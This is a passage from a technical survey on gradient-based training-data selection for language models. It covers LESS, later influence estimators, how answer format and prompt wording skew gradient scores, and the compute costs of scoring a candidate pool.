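Xia and colleagues built LESS to apply TracIn to instruction tuning, where the optimiser, the varying lengths of answers and the number of parameters all cause difficulties. The method has six steps:

1. **Warm up the model.** Train it with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. TracIn needs checkpoints from training, but in normal use these would depend on the very data one is trying to select. The warm-up supplies them in advance.
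2. **Compute an update for each candidate at each checkpoint.** Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Apart from a small constant, it moves each parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. LESS takes both averages from the warm-up, adds the candidate's gradient and calculates the resulting update, $\Gamma(z)$.
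3. **Shrink the updates.** Apply a random projection, with a matrix of +1s and −1s, which reduces each update from 135 million numbers to 8,192 for Llama 2 7B.
4. **Compute the query gradients.** Average them within each subtask, such as one school subject or one language, and project them with the same matrix.
5. **Score each candidate.** At each checkpoint, take the cosine similarity between the candidate's update and a subtask's average gradient. Multiply by the average learning rate for that epoch and add up the four results. The candidate's final score is its highest score on any subtask.
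6. **Keep the top 5% and train on them.** Training starts again from the original model.

If $\bar g_{j,i}$ is the average query gradient for subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$, the score is

$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(\bar g_{j,i},\, \Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

Taking the maximum means a candidate needs to help with only one subtask. Like ranking by highest similarity to any query, it does not guarantee each subtask a share of the budget.

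#### Why LESS uses cosine similarity

An example's gradient is the average of the gradients of its answer's tokens. In a long answer, these partly cancel, which reduces the average's norm. Suppose the query gradient is $(1,0)$. A one-token answer has the gradient $(3,4)$, and the two tokens of a longer answer have gradients $(2,4)$ and $(2,-4)$, which average to $(2,0)$. The dot product with the query gradient is higher for the short answer (3 versus 2), although the larger component of that answer's gradient is perpendicular to the query gradient. Cosine similarity is higher for the longer answer (1.0 versus 0.6).

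When Xia and colleagues selected data with dot products, the chosen answers averaged 11 to 20 tokens, compared with 105 for random selection. Llama 2 7B trained on this data scored below the random baseline on TyDiQA and BBH and less than a point above it on MMLU. Selecting with cosine similarity instead raised the average score across the three tests by 3.6 points. Cosine similarity still selected short answers for MMLU, averaging about 15 tokens, but short answers suit a multiple-choice test.

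But cosine similarity ignores the size of the gradient. In the example above, a candidate with the gradient $(0.02, 0)$ would get a perfect score, even though training on it would hardly change the model.

#### Results and transfer between models

The pool held about 270,000 examples. The query sets were small, with 285 examples for the 57 subjects in MMLU, 69 for 23 tasks in BBH, and nine for TyDiQA, one per language. The table gives average scores from three runs, except for the untuned and full-pool models. The fifth column shows results for the other two models when trained on data selected using Llama 2 7B.

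| Model and test | Untuned | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS 5%, chosen by Llama 2 7B | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
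| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full pool in five. On MMLU, however, the two stronger models did better before fine-tuning than in any fine-tuned version, so for them selection only reduced the harm from fine-tuning on this pool.

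Keeping only 5% of the pool can also discard too much. On GSM8K, the model trained on LESS's selection scored 21.0, while the one trained on the full pool scored 30.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the many worked mathematics problems in the pool. When a pool contains a lot of directly relevant data, keeping more of it may help more than ranking it better. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, LESS did better, scoring 48.0 against 44.0 for the full pool.

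Data selected using Llama 2 7B worked about as well for the other two models as data selected using those models themselves. Data selected using Pythia, an older and weaker model family, transferred less reliably. On TyDiQA, Llama 2 7B scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 when trained on data selected using three small Pythia models, compared with 52.7 for random data. Within the Pythia family, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 32.6 when trained on data selected using a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9 for random data, though this was a single run.

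#### Which parts matter

Xia and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and measured the average score on the three tests with Llama 2 7B. Without a warm-up, the score fell from 49.3 to 46.2, almost the same as random selection's 46.0. Part of this drop may come from using plain gradients, which was necessary because the untrained adapter had no Adam averages. A longer warm-up on the whole pool raised the score to 50.5. With one checkpoint instead of four, the score was 47.8.

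The Adam adjustment made less difference. With a warm-up on the whole pool, it scored 50.5 and ordinary gradients scored 49.7, though ordinary gradients did slightly better on TyDiQA. Shrinking the updates to 1,024 numbers instead of 8,192 lowered the average by 1.3 points.

Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, in addition to the warm-up. The projected updates filled 17.7 gigabytes, whereas the originals would have filled nearly 300 terabytes at the same precision. Once the updates exist, scoring the pool for a new task takes less than a minute.

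#### Limits

The LESS paper lists the warm-up as a limitation because it makes the method more complicated and adds computation. The average gradient probably also describes long answers less well, since different parts of an answer may teach different things. Selecting individual tokens would avoid this but would take far too much computation. Like other methods that score examples one at a time, LESS doesn't account for duplicates. Lower loss on the queries also doesn't always bring higher accuracy.

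The scores are hard to check by eye, and Xia and colleagues found no clear pattern in the examples with the lowest scores. For the Bengali question on which BM25 matched the language but not the task, LESS ranked an English example of the same task highest. This suggests that gradients can reflect the skill involved as well as the wording, but it is only one example.

### Later estimators

Several methods are meant to recover some curvature information with less computation than a full influence function. TRAK randomly projects the gradients so that the matrix it inverts is much smaller, and it combines the results from several trained models. DataInf replaces the inverse of an average matrix with an average of inverses that are easy to compute. Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores were nearly the same as plain dot products, so this approximation appears to lose most of the curvature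 information.

**Metagradients** include the effect of every training step. Give each example a weight $w_z$ in the training loss, and treat the finished model's loss on the query as a function of the weights. One can then differentiate through the entire run. For plain gradient descent with $T$ steps, the rate at which the query loss falls as $w_z$ rises is

$$\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_q^\top\,(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\; g_z(\theta_t)$$

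Each factor $(I-\eta H)$ describes how a later training step changes the effect of an earlier one. Without these factors, the formula is a sum of dot products much like TracIn. When training runs for a long time near a minimum, the formula approaches the influence function. The table of A and B lists the formula's values for a constant Hessian.

The calculation needs the model's state at every training step, so software has to store the states or recompute them from checkpoints. It is exact only for very small changes in the examples' weights, and discarding most of a pool is a large change. A developer can instead adjust the weights a little at a time, but has to retrain the model and repeat the calculation after each adjustment.

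**In-run Shapley** methods estimate each example's contribution while the model trains. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's gain among the members by averaging what each one adds over every order of joining. Here the group is the batch of examples in one training step, and the gain is the fall in query loss. To first order, an example's share is just the dot product $\eta\, g_q \cdot g_z$. The second-order version subtracts a term for overlap with the rest of the batch:

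$$\eta\, g_q \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H_q \sum_{z' \in \text{batch}} g_{z'}$$

In this formula, $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query loss, and $\eta$ multiplies the sum of the batch's gradients. Suppose the batch holds two copies of candidate A, the step size is 0.02 and the query loss has a curvature of 10 along the first axis. One copy alone would lower the loss by 0.032, and both together would lower it by 0.048. The formula assigns each copy 0.024, whereas dot products would assign each 0.040. The formula therefore accounts for duplicates, but only when they fall in the same batch.

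These methods can avoid building a separate gradient for every example. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the product of an input vector $a$ and an output gradient $b$. The dot product of two such gradients equals $(a \cdot a')(b \cdot b')$, which uses only vectors that training already computes. The scores cover only examples used in the run, so scoring a whole pool this way requires training on all of it first.

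**Influence distillation** reduces the number of gradients needed by calculating influence for only a limited set of landmark examples. It estimates the influence of the rest from vectors that are faster to compute and show how closely each candidate resembles the landmarks. The reduction is largest for big pools, but the estimates are only good if examples with similar vectors also have similar gradients. The method's weights also include a second-order term.

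### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

Gradient alignment can also select problems for reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to each problem and earns a reward for correct ones. The gradient then comes from the model's own attempts, and a problem that it always or never solves gives no signal. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the direction of each problem's gradient with those of the rest of the pool, and weights the comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct attempts. This weight is highest when the model solves a problem half the time. It replaces the length of the gradient, which favours short answers here too. After training on 1,000 of 17,000 problems, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 42.4 on five tests, compared with 34.8 for a random 1,000 and 44.9 for the full pool. LearnAlign has no query set, so it selects problems typical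 of the pool even if the pool is poor. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each problem's gradient with the average gradient on a small trusted set, and recomputes both as the model changes. In a test where coin flips replaced the rewards for half of the training problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 44.4 on two mathematics tests with GradAlign, 39.1 with LearnAlign and 37.2 with random selection. Choosing problems with success rates near 50% gave only 15.2, because the coin flips made the corrupted problems appear to have such rates. GradAlign adds about 65% to the computation for training, and the trusted set has to resemble the target task.

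## What gradient scores measure and how far they can be trusted

Gradient selection requires choosing how to turn examples into vectors and how to pick examples based on their similarity to the query set. Earlier studies changed both together. For example, Xia and colleagues ranked candidates by their best LESS score, while Ivison and colleagues used round-robin picking with RDS+, whose vectors come from a model's hidden states. Nayak and colleagues varied one choice at a time. Other researchers then tested what makes two gradients similar and found that an example's form can matter more than the task it teaches.

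### Ten bands of distance

Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for five target tasks: BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, a programming test and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They sampled a pool of about 200,000 examples from the Tulu 2 data and ranked it by similarity to the query set, using round-robin picking. They then split the ranking into ten equal bands and trained a separate model on the first 500 examples of each band. If similarity measures usefulness, loss on the queries should be lowest for the closest band and rise with each more distant one.

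With LESS vectors, the closest band gave the lowest loss on all five tasks, and loss rose strongly with distance. With RDS+ and GTR-base embeddings, distance and loss were only weakly related. On MMLU-Pro, the farthest band by GTR-base distance gave the lowest loss of the ten bands.

Lower loss did not always mean higher test scores. LESS distance predicted test scores well on four of the five tasks. But on four of the five, models trained on GTR-base's closest band scored higher than those trained on LESS's, despite a much higher loss on the queries. Across ten subdivisions of the closest band, LESS distance still predicted loss, but the test scores were all similar. LESS therefore seems better at ruling out unhelpful examples than at ranking the best ones.

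This test measures loss on the same queries that guided the selection, and GSM8K had only eight of them. LESS is designed to lower that loss, so the result mainly confirms that its estimate works. The test scores are more independent evidence.

### Picking rules and optimal transport

The next experiments selected between 500 and 10,000 examples, always by round-robin picking. LESS vectors gave the lowest query loss on every task and the best test scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ did best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on the programming test when more examples were selected.

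Nayak and colleagues kept the LESS vectors but changed the selection rule. The original LESS rule, which ranks candidates by their best score, did poorly on three of the five tasks, perhaps because it favours a few of the queries. Round-robin selection tended to do best at small budgets, and methods based on optimal transport did better at larger ones.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving mass from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. For data selection, each query starts with one unit of mass, and the cost of moving mass to a candidate is higher the less similar the two are. The method selects the candidates that receive the most mass in total. In the unbalanced version that Nayak and colleagues propose, a candidate can receive any amount, including none. An extra term in the objective spreads each query's mass over several candidates. With their settings, a candidate's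 share of a query's mass is almost exactly proportional to $e^{-c/0.01}$, where the cost $c$ is half of one minus the similarity.

Take the five candidates from the earlier example of round-robin picking, with one query about a word problem and another about a letter of complaint:

| Candidate | Mass from word problem | Mass from letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed of a train | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
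| B: cost of apples | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| C: filling a tank | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| D: asking for a refund | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| E: declining an invitation | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With a budget of three, this method selects D, A and B, the same set as round-robin picking. With a budget of four, it adds C, whereas round-robin picking adds E because it is the letter's turn. Round-robin picking loses its advantage as the budget grows, possibly because it keeps giving queries equal turns after they run out of good matches.

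Another transport method, KNN-KDE, divides each query's mass among its nearest neighbours and gives less to candidates in crowded regions, so near-duplicates share the mass that a single example would have received. This method also did well at larger budgets.

### A limit on the advantage over random selection

A theorem in the same paper limits how much selection can gain over random sampling. It compares a model trained on a random sample with one trained on the subset of the same size that is closest to the query set. The distance here is the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of examples into the other. The two models' test losses differ by at most a constant times the sum of four terms. Two of the terms shrink as the sample size grows, because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely. The third is the distance from the pool to the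 query set, and the fourth is the distance from the closest subset to the query set.

The theorem suggests that returns will diminish, but it is too loose to predict by how much. The main shrinking term is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the budget and $d$ is the number of dimensions. LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers this term by only 0.04%. If the data varied in just 10 dimensions, the term would fall by 26%. The other two distances need not shrink. When the budget is the whole pool, selection has no advantage, yet the bound still includes twice the distance from the pool to the query set. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss, which language models do not have.

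The experiments are more informative. On MMLU-Pro, the difference in loss between LESS selections and random samples shrank as the budget grew.

### Results on a newer pool

Some of these patterns weakened when Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments on 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the SFT data for Olmo 3. LESS distance still predicted query loss, but RDS+ and GTR-base often matched or beat LESS on BBH, GSM8K and the programming test. LESS was consistently better only on TyDiQA. No picking rule was reliably best at small or large budgets, and random selection was competitive at the larger ones.

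LESS distance predicted BBH and programming scores less well, even on the original pool, for SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B, two newer models with much longer pretraining. LESS is therefore fairly reliable for estimating loss on the queries, but whether a lower loss improves the model's answers depends on the pool, the task and the model.

### The same task in different formats

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, designed an experiment to separate an example's task from its answer format. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of code, and wrote each question in seven formats. Two formats asked for true/false or yes/no answers, four were multiple choice with different labels, such as A–D or 1–4, and one put the answer in JSON, a structured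 data format. This produced 35 datasets, so they could compare pairs that shared only the task or only the format.

For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, so that shared vocabulary alone could not make the gradients similar. For each pair of datasets, they then averaged the cosine similarities between one dataset's gradients and the other's.

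Noise in individual gradients lowers these averages. To correct for this, the researchers divided each average by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average similarities between different examples within each dataset. For example, if examples have an average similarity of 0.2 within each dataset and 0.08 between datasets, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

Datasets with different tasks but the same type of format had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. The similarity was about zero for datasets with the same task but different types of format, no higher than for datasets that shared neither. The pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It was present early in pretraining and remained after post-training.

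A likely reason is that a model can have more to learn about the form of an answer than about its content. The probability of an answer is the probability of using its format times the probability of that answer given the format, so the loss has two parts:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(\text{format} \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{format}, x)$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of replying with a single letter and, when it does, a 60% chance of giving the right one. Its loss on the correct letter is 2.30 + 0.51 = 2.81. Training that raises the chance of a single-letter reply to 90% cuts the loss to 0.62, although the model's choice of letter is no more accurate. Raising that accuracy from 60% to 70% instead cuts the loss only to 2.66. A method that selects examples for the largest fall in loss will therefore favour those in the same format as the queries.

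This would help to explain why LESS distance predicts loss so well and why lower loss does not always bring better answers. It would also explain how very small models can sometimes select useful data, since they can recognise a format without being able to do the task. Nayak and colleagues used two models with 135 million parameters to compute LESS vectors for Llama 2 7B, and the selected data matched or beat random data on every task. However, data selected with a Pythia model of similar size was no better than random data on several tasks.

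All seven formats have short answers, so the result may not hold for longer ones. The answer to a true/false mathematics problem contains no solution steps for the gradient to reflect. In longer answers, such steps make up most of the tokens, and task and format are harder to separate.

### Format in the LESS selections

Kim and colleagues also analysed the LESS selections that Xia and colleagues had released, and found that each target's own answer format was more common in its selection than in the pool. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common. Step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TyDiQA.

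Xia and colleagues claimed that LESS goes beyond surface form to find data that teaches the reasoning a task needs. They noticed that many of the selected examples resembled the target in format, but regarded this as intuitive. In their main example, LESS matched a Bengali question with an English example of the same task. However, both answers are years (1905 and 1998), while the examples ranked highest by word matching and hidden states have one-word answers. LESS may therefore have matched the skill, the form of the answer, or both.

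Format strongly affects the ranking but does not determine it. The ratios make exact matches to the target format look more common in the selection than they are. Single-letter answers make up only 0.9% of the pool, so even at 3.7 times that share they are about 3% of the MMLU selection. LESS selected fewer than one in five of the available letter answers and filled the rest of the budget with other formats. The larger change was in length, with long answers falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection.

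### When matching the format helps

A selection that matches the target's format can still be good, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Many benchmarks mark an answer wrong if it is not in the expected format, and a developer may need a fixed format for practical reasons.

In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how far such gains extend to formats not used in training. They wrote twelve tasks in four formats for training and kept two more for testing. With data selected by gradient similarity, Qwen3.5-4B gained 22.8 points over the untuned model on the training formats, but only 6.5 on the new ones. Gradient selection's lead over random selection fell from 15.6 points on the training formats to 7.8 on the new ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell only from 13.9 to 13.0. These leads are unusually large, probably because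 the candidates included deliberately corrupted examples, which random selection did not avoid.

Some skills stayed tied to the format used in training. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another gained 41 to 46 points of accuracy in that format but hardly any in three others.

Learning a short format can also lower accuracy. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B solved 78.0% of GSM8K problems when it had room to show its working. After fine-tuning on data selected by gradient similarity, it replied in about 20 characters and solved 19.5%. Random data gave 16.5% and data known to be clean gave 21.0%, so the drop came mainly from fine-tuning on this pool, whichever examples the developer chose.

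Gradient similarity does not reliably detect wrong answers, so developers still need a separate check for correctness. One of the similarity scores Gan and colleagues tested changed more when they added irrelevant sentences to prompts but kept the correct answers than when they replaced half of the answers with wrong ones.

### Reworded queries

The wording of prompts affects gradient scores too. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* tests this with five versions of each query set, which have the same questions and answers but different instructions, labels and layout. For each version, it uses LESS to select 5% of a pool of 330,000 examples.

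They compared selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. It averaged 48% for Llama 2 7B and 40% for Qwen3-4B. The fraction of each selection that also appears in the other is higher. For selections of the same size with Jaccard similarity $J$, it is $2J/(1+J)$, or about 65% for Llama and 57% for Qwen. Two random selections would share 5%. Still, a change that should not matter replaced more than a third of the training set. For GSM8K with Qwen, the selections shared less than a quarter of their examples.

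Some of the changes went beyond rewording. One version of the BBH queries left out the task description. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, four versions added an instruction that the first lacked. A different selection is also not necessarily worse. Nayak and colleagues found that many subsets from the closest tenth of a pool gave similar test scores.

The researchers propose a method called CIGA to make selections more stable:

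1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, as LESS does, but keep only one checkpoint.
2. For each layer, compute the average size of the updates for the reworded queries, and how much the updates vary between wordings of the same query. Put both measurements on a common scale, subtract 0.7 times the variation from the size, and keep the layer with the highest result.
3. Rank the candidates by the similarity of their updates to those of the queries in that layer alone.
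4. Rank them again by the similarity of their text embeddings to those of the queries.
5. Combine the gradient rank $R_g$ and the semantic rank $R_s$ into one score:

$$\frac{1-\beta}{60+R_g} + \frac{\beta}{60+R_s}$$

The weight $\beta$ depends on the task. It is lower when gradients differ much more between queries than between wordings of one query, and when the most similar candidates are very close to the queries in meaning. If $\beta$ is 0.3, a candidate ranked 1st by gradient and 1,000th by meaning scores 0.0118, which is less than the 0.0125 for a candidate ranked 20th by both.

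The chosen layer was always near the middle of the network, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that early layers reflect wording more and late layers reflect output format more. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between selections, in percent:

| Task | LESS, Llama | CIGA, Llama | LESS, Qwen | CIGA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
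| TyDiQA | 41 | 42 | 63 | 50 |
| MMLU | 62 | 76 | 57 | 68 |
| BBH | 69 | 72 | 49 | 67 |
| GSM8K | 46 | 52 | 13 | 22 |
| HellaSwag | 23 | 49 | 18 | 37 |
| Average | 48 | 58 | 40 | 49 |

Most of the improvement came from using a single layer. Without the semantic rank, the averages were still 56% and 47%.

The effect on test scores was modest. CIGA beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen, while LESS beat it by 0.7 and 0.6. Much of the Llama result came from TyDiQA, where CIGA's lead over random selection was 6.6 points. The researchers had also tuned CIGA's settings on that task. On the other four tasks, CIGA's average lead was about one point for both models. On GSM8K, Llama scored 21.9 with data selected by text embeddings alone and 19.6 with data selected by CIGA.

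### Checking a selection for sensitivity to wording

A developer can run this check before training on the selected data. The first two steps add little computation because only the queries' gradients change, not the candidates'.

1. Write four more versions of the query prompts. For a mathematics problem, "Solve the following math problem" might become "Read the problem and give the answer", with "Solution:" in place of "Answer:". Keep the question, the answer and any information the model needs.
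2. Select the same number of examples with each version, and calculate the share of examples in common for each of the ten pairs of selections.
3. For comparison, repeat the selection with the original wording but a different random warm-up set. If those two selections also differ a lot, the wording is not the main cause of the instability. This step takes far more computation, because a new warm-up changes the checkpoints and therefore every candidate's gradient, so it is worth doing only if agreement in step 2 is low.
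4. If agreement is low, train one model on each of the two selections that differ most. Similar test scores would mean that the instability does little harm. Otherwise, average each candidate's score over the five wordings before selecting.

### Checking a selection for format matching

This check shows whether gradient scores add anything beyond the right mix of formats.

1. Label the answer format of every candidate. Kim and colleagues used simple rules, applied in this order: a bare yes, no, true or false; more than 25 words with signs of reasoning, or a final "the answer is (X)"; a single option letter where the prompt offers options; a bare number; valid JSON; at most 12 words; and anything else. The rules agreed with labels assigned by hand on 27 of 30 examples, so a larger sample is worth checking on a new pool.
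2. Divide each format's share of the selection by its share of the pool. Look at the shares themselves as well, since a rare format can have a high ratio and still supply few examples.
3. Draw a random sample with the same mix of formats as the selection. In the LESS pool, for example, short answers make up 25% of the examples and about 48% of the TyDiQA selection. A matched sample of 13,533 examples would therefore have about 6,450 short answers chosen at random, with the other formats also in the same proportions as in the selection.
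4. Train one model on the selection and another on the matched sample. If they score about the same, the gradients have found little more than the format, and the simple rules could replace them.
5. Test both models in at least one format that is absent from the training data, and allow enough tokens for a full answer. A lead that disappears in the new format is useful only if the model will always answer in the old one.

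## What selection costs and when it pays

Most of the experiments so far gave every method the same number of training examples and did not count the resources used to choose them. That comparison suits a developer who can train on only a limited number of examples. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power could instead skip the scoring and train on more randomly chosen examples.

### Counting the cost of scoring

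Yin and Rush put both costs under one limit. In the notation used here, the task is to find

$$\arg\min_{S \subseteq D} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_T}\big[\ell(\theta_S; z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

where $K$ is the total compute. The second cost covers the whole pool $D$, because a method has to score the candidates it rejects as well as those it keeps.

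*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) uses the common approximation that a model with $N$ parameters needs $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass and $6N$ for training, which adds a backward pass. A more detailed count by Yin and Rush for Llama 2 models is 12 to 20% higher. Suppose a pool holds a million examples of equal length, and the same model does the scoring and the training. One forward pass over the pool then takes as many operations as two epochs of training on a sixth of it, or about 167,000 examples. Computing full gradients for the pool at four checkpoints takes $24N$ operations per token, twice as many as two epochs of training on the entire pool.

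LoRA gradients take somewhat less computation than full gradients, because the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights. In *LESSER*, Zhang and colleagues calculate that LESS's LoRA gradients at four checkpoints take 9.7 times as much computation as their own method, which needs one forward pass. With full gradients, the ratio would be 12.

Because selection uses compute, a fair random baseline should get the same compute as selection and training combined. If a forward-pass method selects 50,000 examples from the million and the model trains on them for two epochs, the same compute would be enough for two epochs on about 217,000 random examples. A comparison with 50,000 random examples measures the quality of the selected examples without counting the compute used to select them.

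Some developers also have to buy their data. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang and colleagues give each example a price and cap the total spent. Their method, which first divides the selection among domains, achieved at least 89% of the best possible performance at every budget they tested. The cap doesn't include the compute needed to choose the examples.

### More than 600 fine-tuned models

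Yin and Rush measured the trade-off by fine-tuning more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their pool held about 270,000 examples, or 96 million tokens, and they trained for one epoch on 2.5 to 100% of it. They picked examples at random, with BM25, with a small embedding model, by perplexity or with LESS. For perplexity and LESS, a 7-billion-parameter model always did the scoring, whatever the size of the model in training. Their cost estimates give these figures for scoring the pool, as a share of the cost of one training epoch on all of it:

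| Scoring method | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Small embedding model | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 184% | 98% | 17% |

The estimate for LESS is low because Yin and Rush inferred it from the run times in the LESS paper. Counting operations instead would give three to four epochs for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the comparison favours LESS.

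With the number of training examples fixed, LESS scored best and perplexity came second. With total compute fixed, the order reversed for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. BM25 and the embedding model were on the efficient frontier, meaning no other run scored higher for the same compute or less. BM25 had only a small advantage over random selection in the original LESS tests, but it uses so little compute that it doesn't need a large one. At 70 billion parameters, perplexity and LESS overtook the methods that needed less compute once the selection exceeded 5% of the pool.

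To estimate where the order changes, Yin and Rush fitted a curve in which the score $P$ rises towards a ceiling as total compute $C$ grows:

$$P = P_0 + (\bar P - P_0)\big(1 - e^{-\lambda C / C_D}\big)$$

Here $P_0$ is the score before fine-tuning, $\bar P$ is the highest score attainable, $C_D$ is the compute needed to train on the whole pool, and $\lambda$ measures how quickly a method turns compute into a better score. In an extrapolation from the two smaller model sizes, selecting by perplexity becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and LESS when it is about 10 times the size. The 70-billion-parameter runs support the ratio for LESS. The ratio for perplexity implies a threshold of about 35 billion parameters, but the study had no model near that size.

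Models trained on LESS's selections beat the full-pool models in five of the nine cases in the original paper. The curve rules out such results because it assumes that every method reaches the same ceiling after one epoch. Under that assumption, a selection method that uses more compute than an epoch of training would never be worth using. But when a pool contains material that harms the target task, selection can improve the model in ways that no amount of extra training on that pool would.

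LESS can also become worthwhile for smaller models when many target tasks share one set of gradients. For a 7-billion-parameter model tested on MMLU, LESS matched the frontier when 10 tasks shared the gradients and passed it with 20. Most other combinations of model and benchmark needed fewer tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model passed the frontier at 10 tasks on MMLU and BBH, and at 5 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

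On MMLU and BBH, LESS reached the frontier when its compute per trained model (the table's figure divided by the number of tasks) fell to about a fifth of an epoch. This is close to its 17% share for the 70-billion-parameter model. On IFEval, it reached the frontier at 37 to 49% of an epoch. Sharing the gradients among tasks and scoring with a much smaller model therefore seem to be two ways to reach the same threshold.

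Sharing computation across target tasks helps less when the candidate pool changes. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) reports that selection took 187 GPU-hours with LESS, 125 with Train on Validation, and 58 with TACS, the paper's own method. Warm-up runs and candidates' gradients accounted for 99% of the LESS total. TACS used the least compute with several pools, while LESS had the advantage only when a very large number of target tasks used one fixed pool.

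### Reducing the cost of gradients

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, divide the compute that gradient selection needs into three factors: the compute for one example's gradient, the number of candidates that need a gradient, and the number of times a method recomputes those gradients. Researchers have found ways to reduce each factor.

#### Gradients from the last layer

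The LESSER method lowers the cost per example by using only the gradient of the model's output layer. This layer multiplies the hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix to produce the probabilities $p_t$ of all possible next tokens. Up to a constant, its gradient for one answer is

$$\sum_t (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top$$

where $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. A forward pass already produces $p_t$ and $h_t$, so the method needs no backward pass through the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it runs 17.8 times as fast as LESS with four checkpoints and 4.4 times as fast as LESS with one.

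The tests of LESSER covered four models, five tasks and three selection sizes. Its scores differed from LESS's by an average of 1.3 points in either direction, and from random selection's by 2.6. On Llama 2 7B, LESS did better on TyDiQA and BBH, LESSER did better on programming, and the two were nearly equal on the other tasks. LESSER also uses the original model without a warm-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the gradients.

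#### Compressed proxies

Researchers can select data with a smaller model from the same family as the one they will train, but such models come in only a few sizes and may learn differently from the larger model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, instead compress the model to be trained. Their method, IProX, replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones.

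Ordinary compression keeps the parts of $W$ that best reproduce its entries. In a small test network, this preserved the loss fairly well but soon distorted the influence scores. IProX therefore first rescales the matrix to $C_\delta^{1/2}\, W\, C_h^{1/2}$, where $C_h$ describes the size and direction of the layer's inputs and $C_\delta$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. It then keeps the largest components and undoes the scaling. This protects the weights that matter most for influence, which are those where inputs are large and the loss is sensitive to the layer's outputs. A short training stage then brings the proxy's gradients and output probabilities closer to the original model's.

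For Llama 3.2 3B, calculating influence took about 90 minutes with the model itself and 40 with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. With IProX it took 43 to 51 minutes, including the time to build the proxy. The table gives average scores on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA after training on the top 5% of a pool of 15,000 examples, with the size of each proxy in brackets:

| Model in training | Data selected by the model itself | By a smaller model of the family | By the smallest IProX proxy | By the largest IProX proxy |
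|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) |
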